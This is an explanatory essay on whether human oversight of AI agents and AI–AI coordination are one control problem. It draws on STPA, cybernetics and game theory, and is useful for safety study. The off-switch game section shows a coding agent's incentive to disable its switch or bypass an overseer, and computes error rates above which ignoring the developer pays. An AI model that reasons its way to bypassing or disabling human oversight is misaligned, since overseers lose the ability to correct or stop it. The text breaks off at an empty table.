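# Whether human–AI oversight and AI–AI coordination are one control problem

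## The two kinds of interaction and what "one control problem" could mean

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions and responding to their results. People supervise these agents, which increasingly work alongside other agents. Researchers have mostly treated supervising an AI system and coordinating several of them as separate subjects. But both involve acting, observing the result and correcting, which suggests that they may be one control problem.

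A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a payments program. The agent reads the files, edits some, runs the tests, and tries again when two fail. The developer reviews the proposed changes, rejects one that would delete customer records, and can stop the run at any time.

Now suppose three agents are changing the same codebase. One renames a function, another writes new code that calls the function by its old name, and the third rewrites the tests for an outdated version of the program. Each agent followed its instructions, but the program does not run, and none had the authority to tell the others to stop.

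Larger versions of the second case already exist. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 instances of Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, to work on one codebase with no person actively intervening. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that can build the Linux kernel. Carlini's opening sentence introduces the arrangement as a new approach to *supervising* language models, so it already combines oversight with coordination. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms in mid-2026 for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found that few connect agents on purpose. Agents working for different people may still encounter each other in shared documents,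 calendars and code without being deliberately connected.

### Agents, loops, principals and peers

Reid and colleagues describe an agent's working cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat. The language model plans, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions and passes the outcomes back as new input. By their definition, a system without this cycle is not an agent. The cycle is a feedback loop, meaning that the result of one action becomes an input to the next.

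The developer forms a second, slower feedback loop around the agent by reading a change, correcting it and reading again. The three agents' loops are connected because each agent observes, among other things, what the other two have just done. The developer and the agents are all controllers in the broad sense of people or machines that choose actions to keep a process within goals or limits.

Some coding tools add an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job into parts and assigns them to other agents, called subagents, which return their results to it.

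A principal is a person or organization that an agent acts for and whose instructions it must follow. An agent can have several principals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. A peer is an agent with no authority over the other agents it deals with. The three agents in the codebase are peers even if the same developer started all of them.

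Coordination is the fitting together of several agents' actions when the result depends on all of them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, take up an older theory by Malone and Crowston that sorts the dependencies into three classes, and a codebase has examples of each:

- One activity's output may be another's input, as when a function must exist before other code can call it.
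- Two activities may need the same resource, such as a file or a computing budget.
- Two activities may have to happen at related times, like a change to a database and a change to the program that reads it.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen distinguish coordination from cooperation, which is a matter of incentives. Drivers coordinate by settling on a side of the road and cooperate by keeping to it even though overtaking would sometimes benefit them. Three agents working for one developer mostly have coordination problems, while agents working for competing firms are likely to have problems with cooperation too.

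### Oversight and control

Oversight is watching an agent's conduct with the authority to correct or stop it. A colleague who follows the agent's edits but has no right to reject them is not overseeing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the same structure as two layers, a task layer where the work happens and an oversight layer around it, connected by monitoring and intervention.

Academic and policy writing often conflates oversight and control. Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. In their account, control happens before or during operation and works by operational means. In the payments example, that would be a sandbox that keeps the agent away from live data, or a person who must approve each change. Oversight either is a matter of policy and governance or happens after the event, like a monthly review of the agent's logs or liability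 for the damage it does. They call the two together "supervision".

They add that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs control. For example, they count red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) as oversight, but it prevents no harm until somebody puts a control in place against those weak points.

Manheim and Homewood concede that some arrangements with a human in the loop blur the distinction between oversight and control. Their category of "active" oversight, in which a person monitors a system in real time and intervenes, is hard to tell from control. In their factory example, a person at the end of an automated production line rejects faulty goods. If the system is defined as the machines alone, the inspector oversees it from outside, but if it also includes the inspector, the same inspection is part of the system's control. They insist that this choice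 is more than a matter of words, because it can affect how the firm manages the line.

Other authors draw the boundary in different places. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that "human oversight" usually refers to personnel who monitor a system while it runs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also treats oversight as a run-time practice, but includes rules that the principal sets before the agent acts. Manheim and Homewood would presumably class those rules as control.

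The broad run-time sense is more useful for comparing the developer with the three agents, because the developer has the authority to stop an agent and the agent's peers do not. The narrower distinction is also useful, because peers can place controls on one another's work, such as a lock on a file or a test that every change must pass, without any of them having oversight of the rest. Even in the simple case, the developer's live review may not provide most of the control. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of a language model's changes to complex code is not meaningful, since even the people who maintain such code often do not understand what a change will affect. Tests and formal guarantees may still help.

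### Three versions of the thesis

No single work is known to state the thesis canonically, and "one control problem" can mean at least three things.

- *Descriptive version:* the same diagram, with a controller, its actions, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives, fits both the developer with one agent and the agents among themselves.
- *Formal version:* there is a reduction from one problem to the other, meaning a conversion such that solving the second problem solves the first.
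- *Practical version:* the same safeguards work for both.

The descriptive version gains support if every part of the diagram has a definite counterpart in both cases, and loses it if one case depends on a feature the diagram leaves out. Authority is the obvious candidate. The version can also fail if the diagram fits so many systems that the match is uninformative. A thermostat and a central bank both act, observe and correct, but we can infer little about monetary policy from that similarity.

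Baum and colleagues compare three traditions of thought about delegation: the engineering of supervisory control, in which a person oversees automatic machinery; management theory; and principal–agent theory, the economics of delegating to someone who knows more than the principal and may want something else. They find that all three deal with the same pattern. They think the vocabulary of principal–agent theory transfers cleanly to AI agents, but not its assumption that the agent has interests of its own, which the principal must align through incentives. They also doubt that a manager can reliably check in conversation whether an AI agent has understood, as management theory assumes is possible with a subordinate. Their comparison is between ways of delegating, so it does not test the thesis directly, but it does show that traditions with incompatible assumptions can share a common pattern.

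The formal version is a stronger claim. To support it, someone would need to construct an explicit mapping that states the players, actions, information and goals on each side, and prove that solutions on one side translate back to the other. A case that remains unsolved on one side after someone has solved its counterpart would be evidence against the claim.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) come close to asserting such a reduction in one direction. They argue that once a machine's preferences are as its human principal intends, the pair has purely common interests, which makes it an edge case among cooperation problems. A complete theory of cooperation would then cover the supervised agent as well. The reduction would not work in the other direction, because solving an edge case does not solve the rest. The argument also applies only after alignment,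 the work of making the machine's preferences match the human's, has succeeded. Dafoe and colleagues leave that work largely outside their field, which takes preferences as given. A developer who is unsure whether the agent is trustworthy still faces the problem that the argument assumes is solved.

A safeguard that reduced harm when tried in both arrangements would be evidence for the practical version, and one that worked in one arrangement but failed or backfired in the other would be evidence against it. Several designs largely assume the practical version. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes one framework of roles, authority, monitoring and trust for human and AI delegators and delegatees. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) moves human approval out of individual applications and into a separate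 layer, so that the same policies apply across workflows with many agents. Both are design proposals, and the fact that an approval layer can be installed in both settings is not evidence that it catches the same share of errors in each.

Reid and colleagues reject the practical version as a general rule, writing that governing a multi-agent system is "not just scaled-up single agent governance". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, which describes work the foundation wants to fund, says only that mechanisms designed for individual agents "may not straightforwardly scale" to large populations. The question probably has no single answer, because people adopt safeguards one at a time. Reid and colleagues think that minimal permissions, separation of duties and audit trails extend from human organisations to AI agents, but that the threat of dismissal does not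 work on an agent whose identity lasts for one session.

Support for one of the three versions is not partial support for the next. A diagram can show that a controller receives feedback without showing why the feedback is bad. The developer may be unable to tell whether the agent's account of its work is accurate, while the three agents may have accounts that were accurate until the files changed a minute ago. Both problems affect the same feedback arrow in the diagram, but fixing one may not fix the other.

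A reduction may hold only for idealised players who reason without error and know one another's goals, or it may require more computation than is practical. Real safeguards depend on tired reviewers and incomplete logs. Conversely, a safeguard can work in both arrangements without a reduction. Keeping a record of every action, for example, may help in both simply because software leaves records. Course slides from UT Austin on parallel subagents illustrate the gap between description and practice. They say that the vocabulary students learned for dividing work among themselves also applies to agent workers, but that the coordination overhead remains, and they put the cost of multi-agent work at up to about 15 times that of a chat.

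### Sorting the cases

The first opening case has a human supervisor with authority, while the second has only agents, none with authority over the others. The table separates human involvement from authority. Its rows follow the distinction Tomašev and colleagues draw between hierarchical delegation, such as from an orchestrator to a subagent, and delegation between agents of equal standing.

| | A human and an AI | AIs only |
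|---|---|---|
| **Supervision** | A developer directs a coding agent and can stop it | An orchestrator assigns work to a subagent and can reject the result |
| **Dealings between peers** | A buyer negotiates a price with a seller's AI agent | Two AI negotiators settle a contract for two firms |

The usual contrast between human–AI oversight and AI–AI coordination compares only two of the four cells, a developer supervising an agent and AI peers working together. Any difference between them could come from the developer's authority or from the developer being human. Comparing the developer with an orchestrator holds authority fixed. If an orchestrator misses the same errors in its subagents' work that a developer would miss, the problem lies in supervision and has little to do with human limitations. If the orchestrator catches them, developers more likely miss them because their time and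 attention are limited.

The table is only a sorting aid, since actual arrangements often fill several cells at once. The worker Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, for example, supervises a team of AI agents that also coordinate with each other. The two negotiators are peers, but each also answers to a firm.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) offers an alternative grid, based on whether one or several humans delegate to one or several AI systems. Unlike the table above, it includes the case of several people who share one system and disagree about its use. It has no separate category for an orchestrator and its subagent, because every relation in it starts from a human. The paper also notes that a group of interacting AI systems can sometimes reasonably count as one composite system. This raises the factory's boundary problem again, since an orchestrator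 with ten subagents may look to the developer like a single agent.

### Who studies which side

Dafoe and colleagues divide the research into "vertical" problems, which have a clear principal, and "horizontal" ones, in which the preferences of several principals count. Research on alignment and human–machine interaction addresses vertical problems. It emphasises control and, they argue, gives too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. Cooperative AI, the field they were proposing, has the opposite gap, since its main concern is neither alignment nor methods of control.

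Tools for directing agents show a similar imbalance. According to *OrchVis* (2025), human–computer interaction research offers many ways to involve a person in one agent's work, such as planning together or pausing the agent to edit what it is doing, but users' oversight of several agents remains underexplored.

Where safety work should go depends on how much of the thesis is true. If the practical version held in full, a developer with good methods for one agent could use them to run a hundred, and separate research on groups would be largely wasted. If it fails, methods that work for one agent will not be enough for groups, and this may become a problem quickly. *ARCHES* observed in 2020 that most technical safety research concerned one human and one system. It predicted that soon after people learned to delegate effectively to a single powerful system, incentives would increase the number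 of both systems and people with a stake in them. On the optimistic view it described, people would manage this multiplicity by non-technical means, as governments did when they banned ozone-depleting chemicals. On the pessimistic view, they would struggle without technical preparation, as in the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which *ARCHES* attributed to competing trading algorithms. It did not predict which view would prove right, but recommended preparing anyway.

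The Cooperative AI Foundation now seeks to fund work that extends AI control and scalable oversight to groups of agents. AI control aims to keep a system safe even if it tries to subvert its safeguards, and scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. This is a middle position, because extending the single-agent work makes sense only if part of it carries over and part does not.

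## The control loop as a common description

The descriptive version gets its best support from the work of safety engineers, who have long drawn people and machines in the same diagrams. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the basis of her book *Engineering a Safer World*. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the hazard analysis that goes with STAMP, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

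STAMP was a response to accidents in which no component failed. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at landing. Sensors on the legs detected touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but it wasn't in the software's requirements. The software treated a false signal as the landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The design had allowed a controller to act on an incorrect model of where the spacecraft was. Similarly, the three agents in the codebase each followed their instructions, but the program still did not run.

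Leveson treats safety as a control problem, the task of keeping a system within limits. Leveson and Thomas count it as an advantage that this model covers software, people and organisations in the same way. If they are right, much of the case for describing human–AI oversight and AI–AI coordination as one control problem has already been made.

### How the analysis works

A controller in STAMP has a process model, which represents the state of the process it controls, and a control algorithm, which it uses to decide what to do. The controller sends control actions to the process and uses the feedback to update its process model. When the controller is a person, engineers usually call the process model a mental model and the control algorithm operating procedures, but Leveson and Thomas regard the concepts as the same.

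A controller can also be under someone else's control. On an airliner, an automatic controller commands the wheel brakes, the flight crew commands the automatic controller, and air traffic control instructs the crew. Height in the diagram represents authority, whether or not that authority is legitimate. Authority does not guarantee obedience, because pilots may disregard an instruction if following it would make the flight unsafe. Authority also differs from influence, since pilots who declare an emergency oblige air traffic control to respond but do not control it.

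An STPA analysis has four steps.

1. Analysts list the losses that the people concerned will not accept. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Each hazard, turned round, becomes a constraint that the system has to satisfy.
2. They draw the control structure.
3. They go through the control actions and look for contexts in which each would be unsafe.
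4. They work out why a controller might act unsafely, and write requirements to prevent it.

The third step uses a fixed list of four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- The controller does not provide it when it is needed.
- The controller provides it when it does harm.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long, which only applies to actions that have a duration.

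Leveson and Thomas call the list of ways a control action can be unsafe "provably complete", presumably because a controller either acts or does not, and an action that suits the situation can still have the wrong timing or length. An action of the wrong amount or in the wrong direction counts as a harmful action. But the list is complete only for one action by one controller, and it covers only the actions that the analysts included in their diagram.

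### One command, two controllers

In the payments program, the loss is customer records, and the hazard is that a coding agent has write access to live records while it runs a faulty change. The control action is to pause the agent. A developer has the authority to do this in one version, and an orchestrator does in the other. The example is invented, and the table lists only some of the possible reasons.

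| Type | Unsafe action | Why a developer might do it | Why an orchestrator might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No pause while the agent deletes live records | Takes the live database for a test copy | Reads only the subagent's summary, which omits the deletion |
| Provided | A pause halfway through a change, with half the records in the old format | Sees an alarming log entry and does not know a change is under way | Misreads a routine warning as a failure |
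| Too late | A pause after the deletion | The alert sits in a queue | The subagent reports only when its task is finished |
| Stopped too soon | The agent resumes before anyone has checked the backup | Trusts the agent's assurance that all is well | Has lost the instruction to wait from its working context |

The unsafe actions and the constraints that follow from them are the same for both controllers. For example, a pause must take effect before the agent can delete anything. The causes of the unsafe actions differ, so the remedies do too. Fewer alerts might help the developer, whereas the orchestrator needs information from the subagent before the task is over.

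Leveson and Thomas similarly apply the four types of unsafe control action to an aircraft's automatic brake controller, which might, for example, brake during a normal takeoff. They then apply the same four types to the flight crew's command to switch that controller off.

Analysts have since included AI systems in control-loop diagrams. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. The controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent, and the last two also receive commands. In one unsafe action they identify, the safety team shuts down an instance of the agent only after it has produced harmful output. They suggest this could happen because the company's decision procedure takes too long or because a warning reaches the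 team late. They report that STPA needed no adaptation. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool that uses a language model. Its controllers include the language model, a layer of validators and an on-call engineer. The hazards range from an unlogged model call to a report emailed with unresolved validation errors.

### The argument in premises

The case for the descriptive version can now be set out as follows.

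1. A person who supervises an AI agent acts on a process, has a picture of its state and corrects that picture from feedback.
2. An AI agent working among other agents does the same with what they share, such as a codebase.
3. What a controller is made of makes no difference to whether it is a controller, and the four types of unsafe action apply to all controllers.
4. The relations between controllers, including who has authority over whom, fit in the same diagram.
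5. Therefore one kind of control structure describes both the supervised agent and the agents among themselves.

The premise about the human supervisor is hard to deny, even if the supervisor's picture is often poor. The premise about AI agents needs more care. Engineers can usually look up which variables a brake controller tracks, but an AI agent's picture of the codebase depends on the text in its context and on what it learned in training. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It notes that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but have to be reinterpreted for trained neural networks. This makes the analysis harder, but it doesn't show that a learned controller falls outside the control-loop description.

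Control theory offers some mathematical support for ignoring what controllers are made of. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, write the information available to an agent at time *t* as

I(t) = {y(t), m(t), z(t), r(t)},

where *y* is what the agent observes, *m* its memory, *z* the output of its tools and *r* the "interaction signals". The last variable covers inputs from humans and from other agents alike. A developer's order and a peer's message therefore enter the model at the same place.

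This common description leaves out authority. It represents both an order that binds the agent and a suggestion that the agent may ignore as the input *r*. Eslami and Yu also treat *r* as coming from outside the system, so it does not depend on what the agent does. In practice, developers and peer agents both react to the agent's work. When two agents keep responding to each other, whether a small error dies out or grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which each trip around the loop multiplies the error.

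The argument depends most on the premise about authority. The handbook includes a diagram of two controllers that act on the same process, with neither in charge of the other. Horizontal arrows can show messages between them that are neither commands nor feedback. Leveson and Thomas warn that in this arrangement each controller may leave a job to the other, or make false assumptions about what the other will do. The diagram can therefore represent peers, but the basic method gives analysts less help with them than with a chain of command.

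### What the method needed for teams

In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) acknowledge that STAMP had not fully defined the more complex interactions found in teams. They use human teams as their model and want a method that also works for teams of people and machines, and for teams of machines.

They describe any such interaction along seven dimensions. One is the type of controllers (human–human, human–machine or machine–machine), and another is whether the relation is supervisory, between peers or a mixture. The other five are whether the controllers' intentions are cooperative, how widely the controllers are connected, how they exchange information, how they divide roles, and whether they were designed to work together or first meet in the field.

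They then define nine dynamics of collaboration, which in plain words are roughly these:

- *Cognitive alignment:* the controllers' process models agree where they need to.
- *Lateral coordination:* controllers fit their actions together without commanding one another.
- *Mutually closing control loops:* one controller helps to complete another's loop, for example by observing the result of its action.
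- *Shared authority:* more than one controller may give the same command.
- *Transfer of authority:* one controller hands a command over to another.
- *Dynamic authority:* who may give which commands changes during the work.
- *Dynamic hierarchy:* who supervises whom changes.
- *Dynamic membership:* controllers join and leave.
- *Dynamic connectivity:* links between controllers form and break.

Kopeikin and colleagues used this scheme to sort 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, including those in collision-avoidance systems and drone swarms. They found more complex interactions in systems not yet in service than in those already in service, but they caution that the sample does not represent all systems.

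For hazard analysis, the main change is in the third step, where analysts now look for unsafe *combinations* of control actions. Suppose that two agents can each back up a database and can each run a change that rewrites it. That gives four possible actions, each of which may or may not happen, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Ordinary STPA would consider the harm in taking and in not taking each action separately, which makes eight entries. The first agent can safely skip the backup if the second makes one, but if both skip it and one of them runs the change, the records are at risk. A careful analyst could catch this in ordinary STPA by writing the second agent's omission into the context of the first agent's action, but the method would not prompt them to do so. The order in which actions start and stop adds further cases. Three agents with three actions each have 2⁹ = 512 combinations,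 and Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to keep the numbers manageable.

Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis turned this into a full method, STPA-Teaming. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* describes a procedure that covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. With the database, there could be a gap if neither agent was responsible for making the backup, and an overlap if both could run the change. A transfer could go wrong if one agent handed over the job before the other had accepted it. There might be a mismatch if the agent that ran the change had no authority to restore the backup when the change failed.

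The thesis applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and identified causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is some evidence that the earlier analysis left out things that matter in teams, but it comes from a single case, which the method's developer analyzed. Going over a system again with a longer checklist will probably turn up something new, and a causal factor is only a way an accident could happen. The evidence would be more convincing if separate groups of analysts applied the old and new methods to the same system in the same amount of time. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, likewise think that the safety of new kinds of human–machine teaming depends on relevant, reproducible research.

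*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies a different extension, STPA-Coordination, to a Norwegian programme of multi-drone missions. Communication had degraded, roles had been unclear, and the operators and autonomous agents had worked from misaligned intentions. The analysts modelled the control structures and identified unsafe control actions in them. Because they already knew about the coordination problems, the case shows that the control-loop description can accommodate such problems but gives little evidence about whether it would have predicted them.

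STPA has also been extended for human controllers (Thornberry, 2014) and for systems that change their own behaviour while running (Diemert and Weber, 2023), so the need for a team extension is weak evidence that coordination is a different problem. The team extension added nine dynamics, which apply to human teams, mixed teams and machines alone. Most of them concern how controllers share, pass on or rearrange authority and connections, and none depends on whether a controller is a person. In the previous section's grid of cases, the method could stay much the same when an orchestrator replaced the developer, but it needed new parts when peers replaced a supervisor.

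This supports the premise that what a controller is made of makes no difference, but qualifies the premise about authority. A common diagram exists only because it was extended with the features that distinguish peers from a supervisor and a subordinate. Some of these additions are also useful for oversight, such as the transfer of authority, which occurs when a developer takes over a half-finished task from an agent.

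Work on AI does not yet cover all of this. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) treat an AI system as both a controller and a controlled process, but deliberately keep to a simple control structure. They say their framework does not yet fully address some cases, including systems with multiple AI agents, systems with no single controller and hybrid human–AI controllers.

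### How much a controller must be able to do

A control structure shows which actions a controller has, but not whether they are enough. In cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how far a controller with a given number of responses can narrow the possible outcomes (*An Introduction to Cybernetics*, 1956). Variety here means the number of distinguishable possibilities. Suppose D different disturbances can occur and a controller has R responses. If any given response always turns different disturbances into different outcomes, the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R.

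In a simple example, a controller has to keep a dial's pointer at 0. The dial has six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and a disturbance can leave the pointer at any of them. The controller can see the position and either leave the pointer there or move it forward three places. It can bring the pointer to 0 from positions 0 and 3, but not from the other four. From 1 and 4 it can bring the pointer to 1, and from 2 and 5 it can bring it to 2. This leaves three possible outcomes, which is the six starting positions divided by the two responses. With three responses (moves of zero, two or four places), the controller can reduce the outcomes to two. It needs all six possible moves to return the pointer to 0 every time.

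The law depends only on the number of possibilities, so it applies equally to a developer, an orchestrator and a group of peers, whether a person or a program chooses the responses. If one agent can be in four states that matter to the work, three agents can be in 4³ = 64 combinations of states. Four responses might be enough to hold one agent to a single outcome, but under Ashby's condition they would leave at least 16 outcomes for the three together.

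The condition often fails. Restoring a backup returns the database to the same state whatever the agent did to it, so one response deals with many disturbances. A stop command works similarly if the agent has not yet done damage and a halt is acceptable. Peers that cannot stop one another can still lock a file, which keeps it unchanged whatever another agent was about to write. The law therefore gives a common reason why blunt safeguards are useful in both human–AI oversight and AI–AI coordination. It doesn't specify which responses to add, and the count depends on which differences the designer treats as distinct.

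### Losing control at three scales

Requisite variety is one of four conditions in a recent general account of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on loss of control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Whoever sets the goals has to meet these conditions:

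- They can set goals and later change them.
- They have a working control loop that senses the situation, decides and intervenes.
- They have requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of any subsystems are sufficiently aligned, both with the goals above them and with one another where the subsystems overlap.

Control can be lost when any one condition fails, or because of how the conditions interact. Chin and colleagues apply the same conditions to individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. For example, poor sensing might mean that a developer relies on a misleading log, or that a government receives statistics too late to act on them.

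The alignment condition comes closest to the thesis because it covers both oversight and coordination. Vertical alignment fails when a coding agent pursues something other than what its developer wants, and horizontal alignment fails when two agents pursue conflicting goals. Either failure can cause the developer to lose control over the result.

Still, the account supports the descriptive version less than it first appears to. Its definition of who can set goals is wide enough to include machines, but the controllers at its three scales are people, groups of people and humanity, not groups of AI agents. It also uses "control" in a different sense from Leveson. Chin and colleagues are concerned with whether people get what they want. In their view, people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems, and could lose it through disruption even if no AI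 system gained it. Suppose a developer gives up on an agent that ignores instructions and writes the fix by hand. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the developer is in control of the task because they reached the goal. An STPA analyst would record that the commands to the agent had no effect. Anyone who claims there is "one control problem" has to choose between these senses, because a safeguard can succeed in one and fail in the other.

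### One formalism for agents within agents

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, asks for more than a common list of conditions. The post, a conversation with Claude, is about agents composed of other agents, such as a corporation and its departments. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Kulveit counts a collection as an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a useful way to predict its behaviour. This test would probably count a corporation as an agent but not a crowd in a shopping mall.

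Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems, and lists three requirements. The objects at every level must be of the same type, so a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not qualify. The theory must be able to describe real situations, including those in which the whole gains agency to its members' detriment. And its objects must represent intentions in some way. According to Kulveit, a formalism called Cartesian Frames goes roughly in this direction but is better at representing actions than beliefs or goals. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, looks more promising because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs. Kulveit hopes for a breakthrough like game theory, which gave a single mathematics to patterns people had noticed separately in war and in board games.

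A reviewer of Kulveit's post, who had some doubts about the hierarchical framing, offered a small model in which two agents each choose intentionally but the pair they form does not. A choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best option. Each agent can choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose the flip. Each agent's choice can be intentional, because flipping is the best option for an agent that believes the other will anticipate and beat a fixed choice of heads or tails but cannot anticipate a flip. If the pair is treated as one agent, however, two flips produce each of the four possible results with a probability of one quarter, so their value to the pair is the average of the four values. An average cannot be higher than all the values in it, so at least one fixed pair of choices is at least as good as the double flip,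 and no preferences could make the double flip the pair's single best choice.

A theory with the same type of object at every level would therefore also need a criterion for when a group is an agent. It is unclear whether the three agents in the codebase together form one. Even a successful theory might cover only part of the thesis, because being part of something is different from being under its authority. A department is part of its company and also takes orders from it, but a coding agent takes orders from its developer without being part of the developer.

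### Does a diagram that fits everything explain anything?

The obvious objection, already raised with the thermostat and the central bank, applies to all of these accounts. The diagram fits so many systems that it is hardly a discovery that it also fits oversight and coordination.

Defenders of the method can reply that although nobody can refute the bare loop, analysts make claims that may be false once they name the controllers, their commands and the route that feedback takes. Carlucci and colleagues, who used STPA together with two related methods, point out that AI companies describe their monitoring of coding agents as taking place after a session has ended, so a warning about an agent's code may reach the reviewer after the code has been merged. Anyone with access to a company's records could check this by comparing the times. They also found that the published safety frameworks name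 someone who can widen a deployment, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. The analysis can rule hazards out too, since they dropped one pattern, in which data leaks out through side effects, because it was unrealistic under the controls they assumed.

Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that traditional analyses found, and many more. They also report that in some trials the system had already had an accident the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. These reports come from the method's own developers. If they are accurate, the diagram directs analysts' attention to real dangers.

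The reply rebuts the charge that the diagram is useless, but it gives less support to the thesis that oversight and coordination are one control problem. Diagrams of a thermostat and a central bank would also yield checkable hazards, since a thermostat can act on a late temperature reading and a central bank on late inflation figures, but that would not make them one control problem. The content of the diagram comes from what the analysts know about each system, and they have some freedom in how they use that knowledge. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures. A skilled analyst could probably make oversight and coordination look more similar or less similar by drawing the boundaries differently.

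If the two arrangements are alike in more than their diagrams, their failures should share causes as well as categories. The pause example only partly supports this. Late feedback could mislead both the developer and the orchestrator, but a crowded alert queue and a subagent that reports only at the end need different fixes. The comparison changes again with peers, because no agent has the authority to pause another. A diagram of the three agents in the codebase would be useful for showing that this link is missing, but much of the table above would not apply to them without it.

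The descriptive version therefore supports using the same vocabulary for both arrangements and looking for hazards in the same places. Whether the same hazards occur in both, and for the same reasons, is an empirical question. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that the hazards they identified occur in practice. They ask for operational data, such as the time between an alert and an intervention, but few people outside the AI companies have it. Measuring the same interval for an orchestrator and its subagents would show whether late stops are as common when no human has to notice the alert.

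## Treating the human as one player in a game

A control structure shows that a developer can stop an agent, but not why the agent would leave that option open. Game theory offers an answer by describing the players, the moves each can make, what each knows and how much each values every outcome. If the developer is one player and the agent is another, overseeing one agent is already a multi-agent problem, and adding more agents doesn't change the kind of problem. This is the main argument for the formal version of the thesis. Games are also specified precisely enough, unlike control-structure diagrams, to prove that solving one solves another.

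### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal after someone has turned it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give a machine a reason to keep the switch. Their game has a human and a robot. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch.
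- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off.

The robot's action is worth some amount U to the human if it goes ahead, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot receives the same payoff as the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose the coding agent has a fix ready for the payments program. The fix works with a probability of 0.6, which is worth +10 to the developer, and damages customer records with a probability of 0.4, which is worth −8. The agent's options have these expected values:

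- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a developer who knows whether the fix works is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting beats acting by 3.2, which is the expected damage that the developer prevents. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E is the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that she allows exactly those actions that don't make her worse off. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The human's decision is information about U, and free information cannot lower the expected payoff of a player who uses it well.

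The result depends on treating the human as a player. If the developer instead allowed half of all fixes at random, regardless of their quality, waiting would be worth 1.4, less than the 2.8 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of interruption to lightning. A robot that models its supervisor this way has no reason to protect the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

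Now suppose the developer errs at a rate e in both directions, refusing good fixes and allowing bad ones equally often. Waiting is then worth

6(1 − e) − 3.2e = 6 − 9.2e.

This is more than 2.8 only if e is below 3.2/9.2, or about 35%. If e is higher, the agent serves the developer better by ignoring her.

Whether the agent should wait also depends on which kind of error the developer makes. If she errs only by refusing good fixes, waiting is better than acting until she refuses about 53% of them. If she errs only by allowing bad ones, waiting is never worse than acting. At worst she approves everything and both options are worth 2.8, so the agent has no reason to bypass her, even though she isn't preventing any damage.

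The 35% threshold also falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident in its fix.

| Agent's probability that the fix works | Value of acting | Value of waiting for an error-free developer | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
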